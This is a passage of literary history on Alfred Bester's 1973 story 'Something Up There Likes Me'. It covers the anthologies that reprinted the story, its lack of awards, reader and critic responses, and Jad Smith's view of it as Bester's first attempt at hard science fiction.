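In July 1974, eight months after it first appeared, "Something Up There Likes Me" opened two competing anthologies of the best science fiction of 1973. Terry Carr edited one, a Ballantine paperback, and FantLab's *The Best Science Fiction of the Year #3* lists the story as starting on page 1. Lester del Rey edited the other, a Dutton hardcover, where the story directly follows the foreword, according to FantLab's *Best Science Fiction Stories of the Year*.

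Del Rey and Carr both reprinted Bester's story in their annuals but seem to have agreed on little else. None of the seven pieces that follow it in del Rey's book appears in Carr's. Del Rey, who had written for Campbell since the 1930s, also took a second, very short piece from the Campbell memorial anthology. Carr was more adventurous, filling his book with writers like Ursula K. Le Guin, James Tiptree Jr. and Harlan Ellison, and he took only Bester's story from the memorial volume. Donald Wollheim, who edited a third such annual, did not include it. A Goodreads reviewer of Carr's *The Best Science Fiction of the Year 3* notes that Ellison's "The Deathbird" is the only story in both Wollheim's book and Carr's.

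Being placed first in an anthology is a compliment, but it doesn't necessarily mean the editors thought the story was the best one. Editors like to open with something quick by a big name, and "Something Up There Likes Me" was a comedy by a famous writer who had been away for most of a decade.

### Later editions

Author Wars, an online book catalog, lists twenty-five editions of seven books that contain the story, nearly all from the 1970s and early 1980s. After the memorial anthology and the two annuals, the story appeared in Bester's collection *Star Light, Star Bright* (1976). The omnibus *Starlight*, from the same year, combined that collection with another, *The Light Fantastic*. The story is the last piece of fiction in the omnibus, followed only by Bester's memoir.

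Isaac Asimov and his wife, Janet Jeppson, then included it in *Laughing Space* (1982), an anthology of humorous science fiction. They evidently saw it mainly as a comedy, as did whoever translated it for the Spanish edition of Carr's book, where it is called "El satélite travieso", or "The Naughty Satellite". The Spanish title loses Bester's pun on the boxer's autobiography and presents the satellite as a badly behaved child. The Spanish edition has only six of Carr's eleven stories, including Bester's but not Ellison's or Vonda McIntyre's, which both won major awards.

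The story's standing had slipped by 1997, when Vintage published *Virtual Unrealities*, a selection of Bester's short fiction. Auxiliary Memory's *"5,271,009" by Alfred Bester* lists seventeen stories in the book and an introduction by Robert Silverberg. The selection reprints twelve of the sixteen stories in the omnibus *Starlight*, and "Something Up There Likes Me" is one of the four it omits. The editors did not exclude Bester's late work, since they included "Galatea Galante", from 1979.

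Three of those four stories were reprinted in *Redemolished* (2000), edited by Richard Raucci. The Penn Libraries listing shows a mixed collection that includes early magazine stories, a discarded prologue to *The Demolished Man*, and interviews with Woody Allen and Rex Stout. The satellite story sits between "The Animal Fair" and "The Four-Hour Fugue", so the three stories of Bester's comeback appear in the order he published them. The book is a good place to read the story, but it looks a lot like a collection of work that *Virtual Unrealities* left out.

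The reprints made the story easy to find for about ten years, but they are not evidence that it influenced anyone. No writer is known to have named it as a source.

### Awards

Science Fiction Awards Database's *Alfred Bester* records no award or nomination for the story, the only new fiction by Bester it lists from 1972 to 1979 without either. Other work from his comeback was recognized. "The Animal Fair" (1972) was a Nebula nominee. "The Four-Hour Fugue" (1974) was a Hugo nominee and came sixth in *Locus* magazine's readers' poll. His novel *The Computer Connection* (1975) was on the ballot for both the Hugo and the Nebula. The memorial anthology that included the satellite story won the 1974 Locus Award for best anthology, according to its Goodreads page.

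Bad luck explains some of this. The story's length would have put it in the novelette category, where the Hugo for 1973 went to "The Deathbird" and the Nebula to McIntyre's "Of Mist, and Grass, and Sand". It also came out late in the year in an expensive hardcover, which can't have helped. But Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" appeared only a month earlier, also in an anthology of new stories, and won a Hugo.

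Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures*, an essay on Carr's volume, raises the question of whether its stories are still famous because they were so good or because Carr picked them. The essay suggests that award voters used annuals like his to find candidates. That can't be right for the 1974 awards, because Carr's book went on sale after the Nebulas had been presented that spring and Hugo nominations had closed. Carr may still have helped the stories to last, but if so, he didn't do much for Bester's, even though it had the best position in the book. The essay praises five of the other stories at some length and mentions Bester only in lists.

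### Critics and readers

Kirkus Reviews (1973) praised the memorial anthology for "fine work by Bester, Reynolds and others" without saying why, and thought Campbell would have been pleased with the book. The index of Fantasy & Science Fiction lists a June 1974 review of the anthology by John Clute, later one of the field's leading critics.

Nearly all the reasons given for liking or disliking the story itself come from brief reader reviews on Goodreads, written decades later. Those who like the story tend to like its style. In a 2012 review of the memorial anthology, Celeste complains of bland space adventures and picks Bester's story as probably the best thing in the book, crediting his "usual snappy style". Peter Tillman, reviewing the same book, calls the story a standout, describes it as romantic science fiction, and thinks it has the best of Kelly Freas's illustrations. Philip, who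 read Carr's volume in 2024, found some of its more ambitious stories hard to understand. He puts Bester's among the three most successful because it has style and a clear story and doesn't feel pretentious.

The comedy also puts people off. On the Goodreads page for *Starlight*, Rena Sherwood calls it a "supposedly humorous story about satellites" and one of the worst things Bester wrote. A Spanish reader named Oscar gave up partway through and called it very weak. Neither says much more, and there may not be much more to say about a farce if the reader doesn't find its prudish satellite funny, since the rest is two cities on fire and a bickering couple.

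The most useful evidence comes from one reader, Craig, who seems to have reviewed three of the books that contain the story. In a 2020 review of the memorial anthology, he names it among the few stories he liked most. In a 2021 review of Carr's annual, he places it among the good stories rather than the great ones. In a 2026 review of *Starlight*, he lists five classics by Bester and doesn't include it. His opinion needn't have changed, since the story looks strong beside the other tributes to Campbell, respectable beside the best of 1973, and minor beside what Bester wrote in the 1950s.

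Other admirers of Bester rank it much the same way. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reserves its highest praise for the stories and novels he published in the six years from 1950. The critic Rich Horton, commenting on another of Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* essays, about *Starlight*, calls "5,271,009" and "Fondly Fahrenheit" two of the greatest science fiction stories ever, with "The Pi Man" and "They Don't Make Life Like They Used To" nearly as good. The newest of those four is from 1963, ten years before "Something Up There Likes Me".

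None of these readers discusses Florinda Pot, though some notice how Bester writes women. On the *Starlight* page, Graham P. objects to the misogyny in "Time Is the Traitor", and Cuauhtemoc mentions women who desperately need men's protection in "Adam and No Eve" and "They Don't Make Life Like They Used To". They would have less to complain about in the plot of the satellite story. Pot is the engineer, she works out the timing of the kick with Madigan, and he is as frightened and useless as she is once the cities burn. The romance between two colleagues who at first can't stand each other was a stock routine by 1973, and a reader could fairly find it tired.

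Only a couple of readers treat OBO as an idea worth thinking about. One, who posts as Thrift Store Book Miner, wrote in 2025 that the story takes up a now widely discussed subject, what might happen if an AI became sentient. Graham P. can't decide whether OBO is a pacifist AI, a computer "infected by space germs" or a childlike devil. "Pacifist" is an odd description, since OBO has burned two cities. Germs would suit a satellite full of biology experiments, and they explain how OBO woke up at least as well as the kick does.

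The story opened two best-of-the-year volumes, but Worlds Without End, a database where members rate science fiction, shows only one rating for it and no reviews. Scholars have neglected Bester in general. A review quoted on University of Illinois Press' page for Jad Smith's *Alfred Bester* calls the book the first monograph on him and says that he has had "shockingly little academic attention". Another review notes that even Smith puts most of the emphasis on the two famous novels.

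### Smith's judgment

Smith calls the satellite story Bester's "first genuine attempt at hard SF in his career", built on the research for the satellite book, and adds that Bester did not continue in that direction. He describes the satellite as hostile to humanity but willing to spare its creators.

"Hostile" is too strong a word for a satellite that burns cities only when attacked. The claim about hard science fiction is better supported, because the engineering in the first half of the plot is sound, both in the trouble with the boom and in the wait for each pass.

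Bester may also have drawn on a real satellite failure. Jerry, another reader of *Starlight*, recalls that one of the curious facts Bester collected for his fiction was the disappearance of Syncom 1. This NASA communications satellite went silent in February 1963, seconds after firing its kick motor, the rocket motor meant to put it into its final orbit. "Something Up There Likes Me" is the only story in *Starlight* about a satellite, so Bester probably had Syncom in mind for it. The loss of contact could easily have suggested a story about a satellite that starts talking, though this is a guess.

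The second half fits the label of hard science fiction much less well. Writers in that genre often allow themselves one impossible thing and work out its consequences strictly. Bester has at least two, since the jolt that wakes OBO does not explain how it could burn a city from orbit. Christ and Pop Culture's *Science Fiction's Dark Star* says that Bester was not a hard science fiction writer and that his favorite science was psychology. Even in this story about a satellite, OBO's shame about its parents matters more to the plot than any of its instruments.

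In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Jad Smith* (2021), Smith describes Bester as a writer who made language central to his invented worlds so that he could put more emphasis on psychology and culture. The satellite, OBO, fits that description well, since it shows its mind mostly through words, including the misspelled "illikit". Bester took the machinery from NASA and used it to write about his usual subjects of language, psychology and culture.

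Smith's word "attempt" allows for this, and "first" is mostly fair too. The best counterexample is "Adam and No Eve", which Campbell published in 1941. In it, an inventor's new rocket fuel sets off a reaction that consumes the Earth's surface, and the bacteria in his dying body may start life again in the sea. The biology at the end is thoughtful, but the fuel is a plot convenience, and Bester doesn't seem to have researched it as he later researched satellites.

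Smith is right that Bester went no further in this direction. His next story, "The Four-Hour Fugue", appeared in *Analog*, a magazine known for hard science fiction, but it is about a perfume chemist who wanders the streets at night following a scent and remembers nothing afterward. *The Computer Connection* followed. In it, a supercomputer called Extro, which controls machinery all over the Earth, takes over a scientist and turns against people. The novel reuses the earlier story's idea of a computer that controls other machines, but without the solar panels.
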